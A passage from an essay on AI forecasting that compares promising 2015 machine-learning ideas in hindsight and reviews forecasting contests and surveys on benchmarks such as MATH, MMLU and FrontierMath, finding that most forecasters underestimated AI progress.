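Anyone who chooses such values today knows that all four steps succeeded, which probably raises the values. Looking at other ideas that had similar results at the time can partly correct for this. Four methods from 2014 and 2015 used unlabelled text to classify the IMDB film reviews: Paragraph Vectors, Johnson and Zhang's frozen networks, and Dai and Le's autoencoder and language model. The language model had the highest reported error of the four, but it became the standard method. A forecaster who ranked the four by their scores would have picked Johnson and Zhang's, which led to strong text classifiers but not to a general model. A forecaster who preferred a more general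 approach might have picked Skip-Thought, but its frozen sentence vectors did not lead to record results.

Grace and colleagues' survey also records other ideas that seemed promising then. One of its milestones was learning to sort long lists of numbers without being given the form of the solution. To explain this milestone, Grace and colleagues cited three recent designs: the Neural Turing Machine, which has a separate memory that it learns to read from and write to; the Neural GPU, which had learned to add very long numbers; and the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, which learns from step-by-step records of running programs. None of the three became the usual way to get a computer to produce an algorithm. Alexander's judges counted the sorting milestone as met in 2022, apparently by ChatGPT, a descendant of GPT.

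Skip-Thought, these three designs and the four film-review methods make eight ideas, and one of them took over its field. That share, 12%, roughly matches the estimate above, but the match means little because the eight are not a random sample. They leave out ideas from 2015 that nobody remembers, so the true share of successes must be lower.

It is also hard to say when an idea has led to nothing. Łukasz Kaiser, who helped design the Neural GPU, went on to co-write the transformer paper, which lists a later version of the Neural GPU among earlier attempts to process a whole text in parallel. Sequence autoencoders are related to models that learn to restore damaged text. A laboratory that had backed either idea in 2015 would have chosen the wrong method but might still have been well placed three years later.

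Hindsight similarly makes the doubters look foolish. Howard's friends were wrong when they told him that his idea would not work, but if they had said the same about eight ideas like these, they would have been right about seven.

### Forecasts made after scaling trends were known

If the missing curves were the main obstacle, forecasts should have improved once people had them. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, began testing this in August 2021, about a year after GPT-3's release and after Kaplan and colleagues had published their scaling laws. He paid for forecasts of the best scores AI would reach each June on four benchmarks. They included MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level.

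Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the forecasters did badly in the contest's first year. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual figure was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results fell in the far tail of their forecasts. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected in recognising actions in video, but somewhat slower in resisting images designed to fool a classifier.

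Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had not tried hard enough. But he had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026, and the June 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast. He thought most machine learning researchers would have done even worse. One person had told his team that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what the models could do.

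The jump on MATH came from Minerva, a pretrained language model that Google had trained further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. ULMFiT had used much the same method on film reviews four years earlier. So people who knew about scaling and had seen this kind of further training work still failed to predict its effect on a new subject. Scaling curves describe average prediction error, and a modest fall in that error can take a model from failing most problems of some type to solving half of them.

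A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested that it would be better to start from how much scores had usually risen in the year after a benchmark appeared. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. LAMBADA dates from 2016, so a forecaster in 2015 could not have used it, but one in 2017 could have learned from it that a very low first score is weak evidence of slow progress.

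Forecasters who had learned from the first year's results did better in the second. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares its author's predictions from July 2022 with the results. The best MATH result by June 2023 was 69.6%, which fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a public prediction site, was slightly better than his. But the paid forecasters again predicted much too low a result on MMLU. In a separate tournament, forecasters with excellent general records initially gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH result would exceed 55% by 2024, because they had not foreseen Minerva.

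Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a more favourable picture. Its 421 forecasters were mostly early in their AI careers, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. These are their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Measure | Score when they forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
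| RE-Bench: machine learning research (a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies, at an annual rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Some of the starting scores soon went out of date. OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, so some respondents had a more recent score to work from than others. Still, the forecasts were far closer to the actual results than those for MATH in 2021, and one was too high.

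A few people have overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their published scenario of very rapid AI advances and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they described. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

Most others still underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that the general public and people with the best records in predicting world events underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer but also expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The largest errors were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such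 as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026.

Benjamin Todd was more optimistic than most but still underestimated progress. In August 2025 he forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was less than Epoch AI's respondents had predicted for the end of 2025. The score reached 94% by September 2026. He says he erred partly because he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often chose a forecast midway between the old trend and the new one. He says he also misread low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%.
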